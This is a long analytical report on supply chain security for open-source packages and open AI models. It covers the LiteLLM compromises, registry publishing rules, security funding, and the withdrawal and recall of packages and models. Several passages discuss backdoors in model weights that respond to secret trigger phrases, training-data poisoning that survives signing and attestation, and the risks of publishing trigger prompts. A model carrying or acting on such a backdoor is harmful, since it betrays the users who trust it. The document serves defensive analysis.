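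In the first attack, on March 24, a group known as TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* explains that the group had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds, and used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing token. The malicious files did not come from the official repository, so a user who required a valid attestation would have rejected them.

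LiteLLM then switched to trusted publishing and began signing its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. Only one account, tied to one laptop in the office, could approve a release. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that in the week of the second attack, the team had temporarily loosened the approval rule so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes.

On October 21 an attacker used the stolen GitHub credentials of three engineers to release a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI. One account started the release, another approved it and the third deleted the logs. The malicious version was available for an hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The security firm Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. By comparison, it took only 11 minutes to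 catch the malicious Tensorlake package the same month.

LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched vulnerability and found the credentials in its logs. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the project's later analysis pointed instead to a master key that it had accidentally published in May. The team noticed the mistake and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody canceled it.

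This time the build record for the container image gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. A program comparing the two names exactly would have flagged the mismatch, but a person could easily miss the hyphen. The attacker had in effect used typosquatting against anyone who checked the provenance.

LiteLLM set its own rules, so it could relax them when they became inconvenient, and a thief with an owner's credentials could turn some of them off. An approval step at the registry would have been harder to bypass. For example, npm's staged publishing requires someone to approve a release at npm with two-factor authentication, so stolen GitHub credentials alone are not enough. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) notes that maintainers can also configure trusted publishing so the automated workflow can only submit releases for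 approval.

### What Hugging Face requires of publishers

Studies by Meiklejohn, Digregorio and their colleagues show that signing on Hugging Face is optional and rare, and that the hub's scan labels can be misleading for formats its scanners don't support.

These studies do not establish whether Hugging Face requires two-factor authentication from publishers of popular models, how long their access tokens can last, or whether it supports trusted publishing. It may have such rules, so the table lists these points as unconfirmed.

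| | PyPI | npm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | Required to upload | Default for new packages; older ones keep their settings | Requirement unconfirmed |
| Upload tokens | Allowed, but PyPI prefers trusted publishing | Expire after 90 days at most and can bypass two-factor authentication | Time limit unconfirmed |
| Trusted publishing | Optional since April 2023 | Optional since July 2025 | Unconfirmed |
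| Provenance attestations | Included by default with GitHub's trusted publishing and the standard tool | Automatic with trusted publishing | Unconfirmed |
| Publisher's own signature | PyPI dropped PGP signatures in 2023 | npm has declined to adopt it | Optional and rare |
| Malware checks | Monitoring, with removal or quarantine | A scan before anyone can approve a staged release | Scan labels, with gaps between formats |

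Of PyPI, npm and Hugging Face, only Hugging Face lets publishers sign files with their own keys. According to InfoQ, npm has rejected requests for this for a decade because it thought the extra work would deter contributors. Few Hugging Face publishers use the option, which suggests that npm was right to expect little from a voluntary scheme.

### Which rules would work for models

The rules about accounts and credentials would work unchanged for models, because a hub can enforce them without analyzing the contents of weight files. A stolen token lets a thief replace a model as easily as a package, and researchers have found many leaked Hugging Face tokens. A hub could require two-factor authentication, limit how long tokens last and freeze an important account for three days after somebody uses a recovery code. It could also tie permissions to an account's permanent identity, so that someone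 who registers an abandoned name doesn't get the old account's permissions.

Approval by a second person might even suit models better than packages. A company that releases a few large models a year can spare someone to approve each one, whereas some npm packages change every day. It would be harder for a hobbyist who publishes hundreds of quantized copies, although one approval could cover a batch.

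PyPI at first applied its requirement only to the most popular projects, and that limit also makes more sense for a hub. A program may depend on hundreds of packages that its developer has never heard of, but it usually loads only a few models, each of which somebody has chosen. An obscure model is therefore less likely than an obscure package to reach people who don't know they are using it. A hub would still have to include models that others fine-tune or quantize, because a model with few direct downloads can have many popular descendants.

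Trusted publishing needs some adaptation for large models because it assumes that a short automated workflow on a service such as GitHub produces the file, whereas a large model comes from weeks of training on a company's own machines. A hub could accept short-lived credentials from those machines. An attestation would show which system uploaded the weights, and perhaps which code and settings the developer reported using, but reviewing that code would reveal much less about the model than reviewing source code does about a package.

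npm's decision to turn off install scripts has a close counterpart. A hub could refuse new pickle files unless the publisher gives a reason, and the libraries that load models could leave custom code off unless the user approves it. Scanning before release would also help with these files, since scanners can recognize malicious code.

Scans and waiting periods do little to protect the weights themselves. Dependabot's three-day delay helps because people and scanners often discover a malicious package within that time. A backdoor in the weights that responds to a secret phrase would probably be no easier to detect after the delay.

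Quantized copies are the only case where a hub could check the content of weights without understanding them. It could require publishers to identify the original file and record the software and settings they used to round it. The hub could then repeat the rounding and compare the results. Liu and Tsai succeeded in repeating the rounding, which suggests that this is feasible for at least some formats. A hub could also make the copies itself. Either approach would guard against publishers altering the weights during rounding, but any backdoor in the original would remain.

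No publishing rule would catch a backdoor that entered through the training data. A developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned documents could still log in with a hardware key, get a colleague's approval and publish the model with a valid signature and attestation.

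## Who pays for the security of open-source software and of open models

Registry rules cost money to build and enforce. PyPI began its work on two-factor authentication with a grant, and the few volunteers who dealt with stolen accounts struggled to keep up. Much more money for such work became available after a flaw in the Java library Log4j alarmed governments and large companies in December 2021.

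### Log4Shell

The library was Log4j, which Java programs use to record what they are doing. These records often include text from outside, such as the name somebody types into a login form. Log4j treated certain text as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it, so an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record such text. The flaw became known as Log4Shell.

The Log4j vulnerability was an honest mistake by the few volunteers who maintained the library, but Log4j was embedded in so many products that companies and government agencies had trouble finding out which of their systems contained it. They also had no supplier to hold responsible, because most users of Log4j had never dealt with its maintainers, whereas SolarWinds' customers had a contract with SolarWinds.

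Germany's Federal Office for Information Security issued a red alert over Log4Shell. In its *Prüfungsbericht Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024* (2026), the country's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on open-source software, still cites the vulnerability as a reason it exists. The agency adds that global internet companies use many open-source components without paying the developers.

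A fix was available within days, but many people never installed it. Nearly four years later, the flawed version still accounted for 13% of Log4j downloads, according to a retrospective in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

### The 2022 plan and what became of it

The White House held a meeting on open-source security in January 2022. At a second meeting in May, the Linux Foundation and its security arm, OpenSSF, presented a "mobilization plan" to government officials and executives from 37 companies. Linux Foundation (2022) put the plan's cost at about $150 million over two years. The plan had ten parts, including training for developers, wider use of signatures, a team of experts to help projects in an emergency, and yearly code audits of up to 200 critical components.

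Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged over $30 million, about a fifth of what the plan called for. Cybersecurity Dive describes the pledges as services, infrastructure and staff, so they were not all cash. OpenSSF's members also said in an informal poll that they were already spending over $110 million on open-source security.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the six companies fell short of their commitments, though it gives no total for what they eventually spent. Aeva Black, who ran the open-source security program at the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". Black blamed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which several of the companies moved developers from open-source security to AI, including most of the Microsoft experts Black had worked with. Microsoft did not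 dispute this but said it remained deeply involved, and Google said it continued to invest substantially. Amazon's David Nalley said his company was spending more than it had just after Log4Shell.

US government support also shrank. In August 2024, the Biden administration promised $11 million for open-source security, but Black said the government was not following through. Cybersecurity Dive reported that staff cuts and departures under the Trump administration have essentially ended CISA's work on open-source security, although the agency says it is still committed to it.

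The number of audits gives a rough idea of how much of the plan was carried out. In 2025 Alpha-Omega, a grant program linked to OpenSSF, completed over 60 audits and other security engagements, according to OpenSSF (2026). The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges audits, published 24 that year, according to the page for its *Hack to the Future*. The two counts may overlap, since Alpha-Omega pays for some of OSTIF's work. Even if they don't, the total is less than half of the 200 audits a year that the plan proposed. This comparison leaves out audits that other organizations paid for.

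### What Alpha-Omega's grants bought

Google and Microsoft founded Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with $5 million, and Amazon later joined them. By March 2026, Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million.

Alpha-Omega spent nearly $4.5 million in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Much of the money helped to staff security teams at ten organizations, including the foundations behind Python, Rust and Node.js. Before the Rust Foundation received this funding, three part-time volunteers handled security and could only react to problems. The Python Software Foundation employed Seth Larson full-time to secure Python's own releases. He also wrote guides to his work, which the registries for Rust and .NET used in their proposals to adopt trusted publishing.

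Other grants paid for tools. The security firm Trail of Bits added attestations to every package in the official index of Homebrew, a popular package manager, and improved software that PyPI's attestations rely on. In 2025 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, began testing a more secure release system internally with six of its projects, according to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025).

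Audits produced the most specific results. FreeBSD, an operating system, received $137,500 for reviews of its code and development process. The code review found critical flaws that could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take over the computer running it. An audit of the Ruby registry found 33 issues, one of high severity.

Mass scanning achieved less. A contractor analyzed more than 9,000 packages and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them high-severity. Alpha-Omega concluded that open-source projects are "remarkably secure" and that most problems come from outdated dependencies. This reading is generous because the scan looked only for the most common kinds of flaw. Alpha-Omega also hoped to spread good security practices among thousands of small projects, but did not manage this in 2024. It heard that their maintainers would be reluctant to take on more work, and said it would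 keep experimenting.

In the same year, Alpha-Omega tried a narrower approach with the 719 packages that the program Apache Airflow depends on. Airflow's maintainers picked 16 of these projects and contacted their developers personally. Some of the projects made improvements, such as supporting trusted publishing. Alpha-Omega found this personal contact more effective than scanning.

There is little evidence that the grants reduced attacks. Funders and recipients mostly count what they did, such as the 52 vulnerabilities that OpenSSF says its security engagements fixed in 2025. Nobody appears to have compared funded projects with similar unfunded ones. A count of fixed flaws is also weak evidence about deliberate attacks. For example, an audit of xz utils in 2023 would have missed the backdoor that its maintainer added in 2024. Spending on registries is easier to justify, since trusted publishing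 and attestations protect every package that uses them against some attacks.

### Germany's fund and a proposed European one

The German government finances the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays developers under contract to maintain and secure widely used open-source components. The agency began in October 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund. According to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the fund had €11.5 million for 2023 and €17 million for 2024. Parliament's budget committee raised the planned amount for 2025 from €15 million to almost €18.4 million, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*.

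Parliament did not pass that budget before the national election in early 2025. The government had to work with a provisional one, and the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Applications Open* warned applicants that decisions could take several months longer.

*KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026) puts the fund's total support at over €24.6 million for more than 60 projects. The budgets for 2023 and 2024 alone add up to €28.5 million, so that total may be out of date or leave out running costs and other programs.

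Supporters want a similar fund for the whole European Union. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) cites a study that recommended at least €350 million over seven years. The EU has already allocated €800 million to open source in its current long-term budget. But the European Commission concedes in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) that this money lacks a strategic focus on keeping projects going in the long term.

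| Source of money | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| 2022 mobilization plan, as proposed | $75 million |
| Pledges toward the plan, if spread over its two years | $15 million |
| Alpha-Omega's grants, February 2022 to March 2026 | $5 million |
| Sovereign Tech Fund, 2024 budget | €17 million |
| Proposed EU fund | €50 million |

### The March 2026 grants and the trouble with one-off money

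In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), it is mainly meant to help maintainers handle a flood of vulnerability reports that people produce with AI tools. Some of these reports are worthless, while others describe real flaws that someone still has to fix. Black said that the developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was overwhelmed by useless AI-written patches. In *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) say that Google wants the money to help get fixes into use, not only to find flaws.

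Several of the donors sell the kind of AI tools that add to this workload, so it is reasonable for them to contribute. However, the sum is less than half of what companies pledged in 2022.

A common objection to such grants is that they end while the need for maintenance continues. A project can fix everything an auditor finds and still be just as short of maintainers a year later. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem of AI-generated reports, although he thought OpenSSF had the people to help. Alpha-Omega's staff have also written that adding money "isn't a quick fix", because many maintainers of small projects already work on them at night and on weekends.

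GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund spreads out its payments to give maintainers a reason to keep up their security improvements. Each project receives $10,000, with $6,000 during a three-week training program and $2,000 at each of two security checks, six and twelve months later. In the latest round, the fund spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. But $10,000 is roughly a month's pay for a professional programmer in the United States, so it would not have freed the exhausted maintainer of xz utils from doing the job in his spare time.

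Paying salaries comes closer to solving the problem. Alpha-Omega says that giving the right person responsibility for security has had the largest and most lasting effect of anything it funds. But few organizations have managed to take over the cost of these jobs, so they still depend on a handful of companies renewing their donations. The Sovereign Tech Agency has a contract until the end of 2027 and expects an extension, but acknowledges that its future after that depends heavily on politics. Both arrangements are still better for a maintainer than a single payment.

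### What money for open models pays for

Open models receive plenty of funding, but most of it pays for development rather than security. The EU has allocated €50 million to advance open AI models and is putting another €20 million into OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models, according to the Council of the EU. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced support for Ai2, which builds unusually open models. Public data and training code make a model easier to audit, but these grants do not necessarily pay anyone to audit it.

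Some security money also goes to the software around models. Alpha-Omega paid for a review of 25 popular AI projects, including llama.cpp and the safetensors library. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, carried it out in late 2024 and early 2025. They spent only four hours reading each project's code, but found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI applications. They also found that 16 of the projects had no security policy, 20 had dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and none consistently had two people approve each change.

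None of the 25 projects verified a signature, a checksum (a hash used to detect changes) or provenance for the outside data they loaded, which is the most important finding for model files. Two of the ten vulnerabilities came from loading such data without any check. An attacker who took over the host server could have replaced the data, and the program would have used the replacement for training or as model input.

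GitHub says its fund has also helped 67 projects that it considers critical to AI. The fund's latest round included ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. This work is useful, but like the Ada Logics review, it covers code.

OpenSSF's model-signing standard covers the weight files, but it only shows who signed them and whether they have changed. Research on detecting backdoors comes closer to an audit. The US government paid for the TrojAI program, and Microsoft developed its own scanner. Both efforts have mostly tested methods on models into which researchers had inserted backdoors, and neither was set up to check popular models for the public.

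The claim is therefore too strong. Governments and companies do pay for security work related to open models, including research on backdoors. It may still be true that no open fund regularly pays independent experts to examine released weights or improve security at model hubs. None of the grants described here does this, but a smaller program could exist without being widely known, and companies may pay for audits they never publish.

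### Who would have reason to pay

Everyone who uses a popular model would benefit from an audit of it, so each of them has a reason to let somebody else pay. Suppose an audit costs $C$ and is worth $b$ to each of $N$ companies. If

$$b < C < Nb$$

the audit is worth paying for, but no single company will do it. For example, an audit might cost $200,000 and be worth $5,000 to each of 500 companies. Together they would gain $2.5 million at a cost of $400 each, yet any company that paid for the whole audit would lose $195,000.

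The same problem affects open-source packages. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies still don't recognize how much they benefit from open-source software, and have committed nothing. Alpha-Omega partly avoids this problem because its donors are large enough to benefit even if others contribute nothing. New EU legislation will make businesses responsible for the security of open-source code in their products, which should make it harder for them to leave the cost to others. A similar duty for companies that build products on open models would give them a reason to help pay for audits.

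A large company that publishes a model can afford to pay for an audit, which costs far less than training the model did, and only the publisher can give auditors the training data and records. But an auditor paid by the publisher has a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. The hobbyists who publish many of the quantized and fine-tuned copies could not afford an audit. Whoever pays, publishers of large models should at least give auditors access to the data and records.

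Model hubs are in a better position to pay for routine checks, because every upload passes through them and one tool can check many files. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. The price is about a thousand times the grants of March 2026, so Nvidia could easily afford a security team larger than any that Alpha-Omega has funded. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep the hub trustworthy, since people often buy its chips to run open models.

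The purchase also creates a conflict of interest, because Nvidia publishes its own models and would be hosting those of its competitors. People would question the hub's motive if it labeled a competitor's model suspicious or one of Nvidia's clean. An outside body could set the rules for such labels and investigate disputes, with Nvidia paying a fixed contribution that did not depend on the results.

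Governments could pay to secure models that matter to the public but have no wealthy publisher. They already help pay for open models and could reserve part of that money for security. One percent of the EU's €70 million would be €700,000, more than GitHub's fund spent on its latest 50 projects. Governments can cut such funding after an election, as CISA's experience shows. They also carry out supply chain attacks, as Russia did through SolarWinds, so people in one country may not trust an audit paid for by another. Joint funding by several countries would help with both problems.

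### Whether there is anything to buy yet

A skeptic could reply that a fund for auditing weights is premature because nobody can yet audit them reliably. FreeBSD's $137,500 bought a list of specific flaws that its developers could fix. The same amount spent on a large language model might buy a scan that found nothing and could not rule out a backdoor. If users took that result as a guarantee, the audit could do harm by making them less careful.

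This is a good argument against paying for certificates that a model is safe. Alpha-Omega scanned 9,000 packages and found only 75 bugs, even though people understand software flaws far better than backdoors in weights. Scanning a million models would probably produce mostly false alarms, which somebody would have to investigate.

But a fund could start with work that is already possible. It could pay people to repeat the rounding of popular quantized models and compare the results with the published files. They could also compare chat templates with the original developers' versions, which is manageable because so few different templates are in use. The fund could also pay engineers to add signature checks to the programs that load models, since Korczynski and Korczynski found none in the projects they reviewed.

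Better audits of the weights themselves will also need money, because building realistic test cases with large models is expensive. A fund could pay one team to hide backdoors in such models and others to look for them. DARPA, the US defense research agency, recently ran a similar competition for software with OpenSSF's help, offering prizes for AI systems that find vulnerabilities. Competitions for model audits would show which audits work before anyone spent much on buying them.

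## What happens when a package or model is withdrawn

*Availability* means that people can get an artifact whenever they need it. It is separate from integrity, because a model file can be exactly what its publisher intended, pass every audit, and still disappear from its hub the next day. Unlike the software attacks described so far, which exploited users' trust in what a file contained, a withdrawal breaks their trust that the file will still be there, usually without anyone intending an attack.

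### How left-pad broke thousands of builds

left-pad was an npm package that added spaces or zeros to the start of a piece of text until it reached a chosen length. It had only 11 lines of code, according to Slashdot's *How One Dev Broke Node and Thousands of Projects* (2016). In guidance written for OpenSSF, Denbraver (2025) puts its downloads at over 15 million.

Azer Koçulu, who wrote left-pad, also had a package called `kik`, a name the messaging company Kik wanted. When they couldn't agree, npm gave the name to Kik, reasoning that many people who typed it would expect the messaging app's code. Existing versions normally stay available after such a decision, and the new owner publishes under a new version number. But on March 22, 2016, Koçulu deleted `kik` and 272 other packages, including left-pad, without warning.

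Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, npm began recording hundreds of failed installations a minute. Within ten minutes, a programmer named Cameron Westland had published a functionally identical left-pad. npm let anyone take over an abandoned name but not reuse its version numbers, so he called his copy 1.0.0. Many builds still failed because tools such as Babel and Atom relied on a package that required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored that version from a backup about two and a half hours after the failures began.

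The outage lasted longer for careful projects that had pinned a version, while projects that accepted any version received Westland's copy without checking who he was. An attacker could have taken the name just as quickly, so deleting a popular package can create an opening for a supply chain attack. Volunteers took over the other 272 names about as fast, sometimes with dummy packages meant only to keep attackers out.

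### What npm and PyPI allow now

npm changed its rules the following week. Maintainers could still delete a version during its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if the deletion would break other packages. npm would also put a placeholder under the name of any package that had lost all its versions.

Some users responded by publishing packages that depended on every package in the registry, so that nobody could delete anything. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) announced their removal on March 30. The trick still worked years later, when a package called `everything` depended on all of npm's public packages.

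Today npm lets maintainers delete a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. They can delete an older package only if it has no public dependents, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has a single owner. npm (2020) introduced these conditions for older packages so that maintainers would no longer need to ask its staff to delete them. Private programs do not count as dependents, so a company could still lose a little-used package that its products need.

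PyPI is more permissive and lets project owners delete releases at any time, although its *Storage Limits* page warns that this breaks installation for anyone who has pinned a deleted version. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed allowing deletion only within 72 hours of upload, with an exception for test releases. Nine of the 13 registries it compared already restricted deletion. It cited the atomicwrites deletion and several others, including one in June 2024, when the PySimpleGUI project changed its license and deleted nearly all its earlier releases. People had been downloading the package about 25,000 times a day.

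Woodruff and Challande rejected npm's test for dependents because PyPI often can't tell what a package depends on without running its code. They also rejected a test based on download counts, since a specialized package may have only a few users but be essential to them. They withdrew their proposal to limit deletions in September 2025 because Python's process for technical standards did not seem the right place to set PyPI's policies, so the withdrawal did not settle whether limiting deletions would be a good idea.

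Both registries also let maintainers keep a release available but discourage people from using it. Stufft (2019) proposed this for Python in *PEP 592*, under the name *yanking*. According to PyPI's *Yanking*, installers ignore a yanked release unless someone has asked for that exact version. The Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* says the aim is for a person's new request to fail while a computer repeating an old request still gets the file.

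Since August 2025, PyPI (2025) has also published a machine-readable status for each project, which can be active, archived (no longer maintained) or quarantined. Under the standard in Python Enhancement Proposals, a registry must not offer a quarantined project's files for download.

| Action | Effect on a request for the package by name | Effect on a request for the affected version |
|---|---|---|
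| Deleting a release | Installs another release, if one remains | Fails |
| Yanking a release on PyPI | Installs another release, if one remains | Installs it |
| Deprecating a package on npm | Installs it with a warning | Installs it with a warning |
| Archiving a project on PyPI | Installs it, possibly with a warning | Installs it, possibly with a warning |
| Quarantining a project on PyPI | Fails | Fails |

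### Two models that disappeared from Hugging Face

The company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024. Runway had created the model with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. The model's training data came from LAION, an index of online images in which Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse imagery. The researchers also identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

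Runway gave a different reason for the removal, calling it a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", as quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still public. The timing suggests that the criticism played a part, but doesn't prove it.

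People who used the model's old address got a 404 error, the standard message for a missing page. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 assumed that the problem was an unsigned license agreement and asked for access. Another user explained that Runway had deleted the repository and recommended a copy under an account called stable-diffusion-v1-5. ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* is another copy, described as an archival re-upload.

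Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. The next day they apologized, saying they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, in a statement reproduced by Android Authority. By then several people had uploaded copies, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet.

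OctoAI, a company that hosted open models, was already running a copy of WizardLM-2 as a commercial service, which it had launched almost immediately. A later OctoAI post acknowledged Microsoft's withdrawal of the model but still invited readers to try it.

A more recent but less well-documented case also involves Microsoft. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that the official pages for a family of image models began returning 404 errors and that users were sharing copies. It gives no reason for the removal.

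Hugging Face evidently lets publishers delete a model even if many people rely on it. The company can also remove models itself. Stability AI once asked it to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5, calling it leaked intellectual property. According to Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)*, the company marked the model's ownership as disputed and said it might disable the repository, but Stability AI later dropped the request.

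After a model is deleted, other accounts' copies remain on the hub, along with models that people made from the original. Users who need the model must then download it from a stranger, perhaps under a name that looks official. They could have checked Westland's replacement for left-pad by reading it for a minute, but they can't check a copied model that way. A user with a trusted record of the original file's hash can confirm that a copy is identical, whoever uploaded it. Other users have to trust the uploader.

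### When a company switches a model off

A model's developer can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. But if people use the model only through the developer's online service, the developer can switch it off for everyone at once.

In June 2026, soon after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it and the related model Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. It did so to comply with a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and did not explain the national security concern in detail. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After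 Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with changes. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes a new filter meant to block one technique for getting the model to find and exploit software flaws. RANE (2026) reports that an older model, Opus 4.8, would take over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

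The outage lasted 18 days, compared with two and a half hours for left-pad. Customers could not restore the model themselves because they never had the weights. Someone running an open-weight model in the same situation might have faced legal questions about the order, but the model would have kept working.

If a model turns out to have a backdoor, a company that hosts it can withdraw it from every customer within minutes, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only ask people to stop using it. The hosting company can also change the model without changing its name. Customers never receive the file, so they can't record its hash, and they may notice a change only if the company announces it or the answers look different.

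### Why another model is rarely a replacement

Westland could replace left-pad quickly because its task was easy to define. Each combination of text, length and padding character has one correct result, and a few tests would show whether a new version produced it. Most models' tasks are not defined this precisely. Two language models can both answer a question well but differ in wording, format and which requests they refuse.

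People also adapt their work to a particular model. A company may have spent months adjusting its prompts, or may have a program that depends on the model's usual answer format. An adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not fit a model with a different architecture, so the safest replacement for its base would be an exact copy. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told users of one add-on model that its base had disappeared and advised them to use another.

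Small differences matter more when an agent has to take many steps. Suppose a substitute makes the same choice as the original 99% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that it makes the same choices throughout a 50-step task is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$$

Some of the other 39% of runs would also succeed, perhaps by a better route, but the company would have to test the substitute to find out. A scientist trying to repeat a published experiment has a harder problem, because testing even a better model can't show what the original would have done.

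These difficulties arise when the replacement is a different model, not an identical copy. If somebody has kept the weights and the chat template, a withdrawn open-weight model is as easy to replace as left-pad was. Customers of an online service have to either wait for the company to restore the model or adapt their work to another one.

### When the withdrawn file is dangerous

Quickly removing a malicious file protects people who haven't downloaded it yet, but breaks programs that depend on the file and can take evidence away from investigators.

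After Freund exposed the xz backdoor, GitHub disabled the project's repositories and suspended the accounts of the attacker, Jia Tan, and of Lasse Collin, who had done nothing wrong. *XZ Backdoor*, by the security firm Xygeni, defends disabling the repositories because many organizations were still linking to the infected archives there. But the suspension hid Jia Tan's activity in other projects while people were trying to find out what else the attacker had worked on. A copy of the xz code remained on the project's own server, and Przymus and Durieux later analyzed the project's GitHub activity, so at least some of the evidence was lost only temporarily.

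Woodruff and Challande argue that deletions by maintainers cause similar problems. Investigators need samples of malware to learn how to recognize it, and a maintainer who deletes old releases for an innocent reason can look like an attacker hiding evidence. In June 2023, the maintainer of python-sonarqube-api deleted every release before 2.0.2, then deleted conversations about it and rewrote the source repository's version history, so users could no longer easily compare releases.

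Quarantine is a better response to malware than deletion, because a registry can stop distributing a file and still keep it for investigators. PyPI seems to do much the same with deleted projects. A footnote in the forum discussion *Removing quota limits on PyPI* says PyPI rarely deletes their files from long-term storage.

Some files do need to be deleted. One participant in the discussion of *PEP 763* gave the example of a release that accidentally includes passwords or personal information. But deletion may come too late. In an older post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, npm warned that several thousand mirrors copied each new package within two or three seconds. It told maintainers to change any password they had published, since they could not take it back.

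Leaving dangerous files in place is also risky, because people can keep downloading them. In August 2025, more than a year after Freund's warning, the security firm Binarly found the xz backdoor in a dozen Debian container images on Docker Hub, where programmers download images to build on. Xygeni reports that Debian declined to remove them because it considered them historical artifacts.

Debian's decision is easier to defend than it sounds, because the backdoor works only for someone who has the attacker's private key and can reach an SSH server running in the environment. But programmers may use old images without checking their contents. Debian could have kept the files for researchers in a place where ordinary build tools would not fetch them.

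Deleting an open-weight model inconveniences honest users who rely on the official address, and it may not stop people who want the model for harmful purposes, because they can look for a copy. Removal can still reduce casual use, and a hub may have a legal or moral duty not to distribute a model. But hubs do not remove models consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while leaving many similar ones online.

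### Keeping copies and recalling them

The simplest protection against a withdrawal is to keep a copy. For packages, a registry or an independent service can keep one for everyone. When someone publishes a module for the programming language Go, a central server keeps a copy that the author can't delete. The author can instead mark a version as retracted, which works much like yanking.

Storing every model this way would cost far more. When PyPI's developers discussed its storage limits, the whole registry took up about 24 terabytes. The files Meiklejohn and colleagues signed for one model, Llama 3.1 405B, came to 2.3 terabytes. Thousands of volunteers could not mirror a model hub as they once mirrored npm. A company can more easily keep copies of the few models it uses, along with their hashes, templates and licenses.

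A hub could also make deletions less confusing with very little effort by replacing the error message with a permanent page that gives the model's name, the hashes of its files, the date of removal and the reason. Users could then check other people's copies against the hashes, and aki0327 would have known that the license wasn't the problem. If the file was harmless, the hub could instead keep it available to people who ask for the exact version, as PyPI does with yanked releases.

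None of this reaches people who already have a compromised model on their own computers. Software has a partial solution. After Freund's discovery, Red Hat gave the xz backdoor an entry in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws, so people had a shared name for the problem. Security companies also published rules for detecting the backdoor. Administrators could then check their machines for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, wherever they had got them. The Debian images show that a warning doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

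There is no widely used system for telling everyone who holds a copy of a model that their version is compromised. Such a system could start with a signed public list of the hashes of compromised files, which programs such as llama.cpp would check before loading a file.

But a list containing only the original's hash would miss every quantized copy and fine-tuned model, although many of them could still have the backdoor. The sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues studied had 24 fine-tuned descendants, and a recall would have to list each one separately. To find them, the hub would need reliable records of which models came from which. Publishers can leave this information out, and copies that were never uploaded back to the hub would not appear in the records.

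A recall system would also need a rule for who may issue a recall. The publisher is an obvious choice, but may have planted the backdoor. If anyone could issue one, a competitor could falsely recall a popular model and stop people from using it. A false recall would do less damage if programs only warned their users than if they refused to load the model.

A recall is more convincing if other people can check the evidence, and the clearest evidence that a model has a backdoor is a prompt that triggers it. But publishing that prompt would also let anyone use the backdoor against people who hadn't yet replaced the model. Freund's report could describe the xz backdoor in detail without this risk, because using it required the attacker's private key. Investigators of a backdoored model might have to share the prompt privately with a few trusted testers first and publish only the hashes and a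 general warning.
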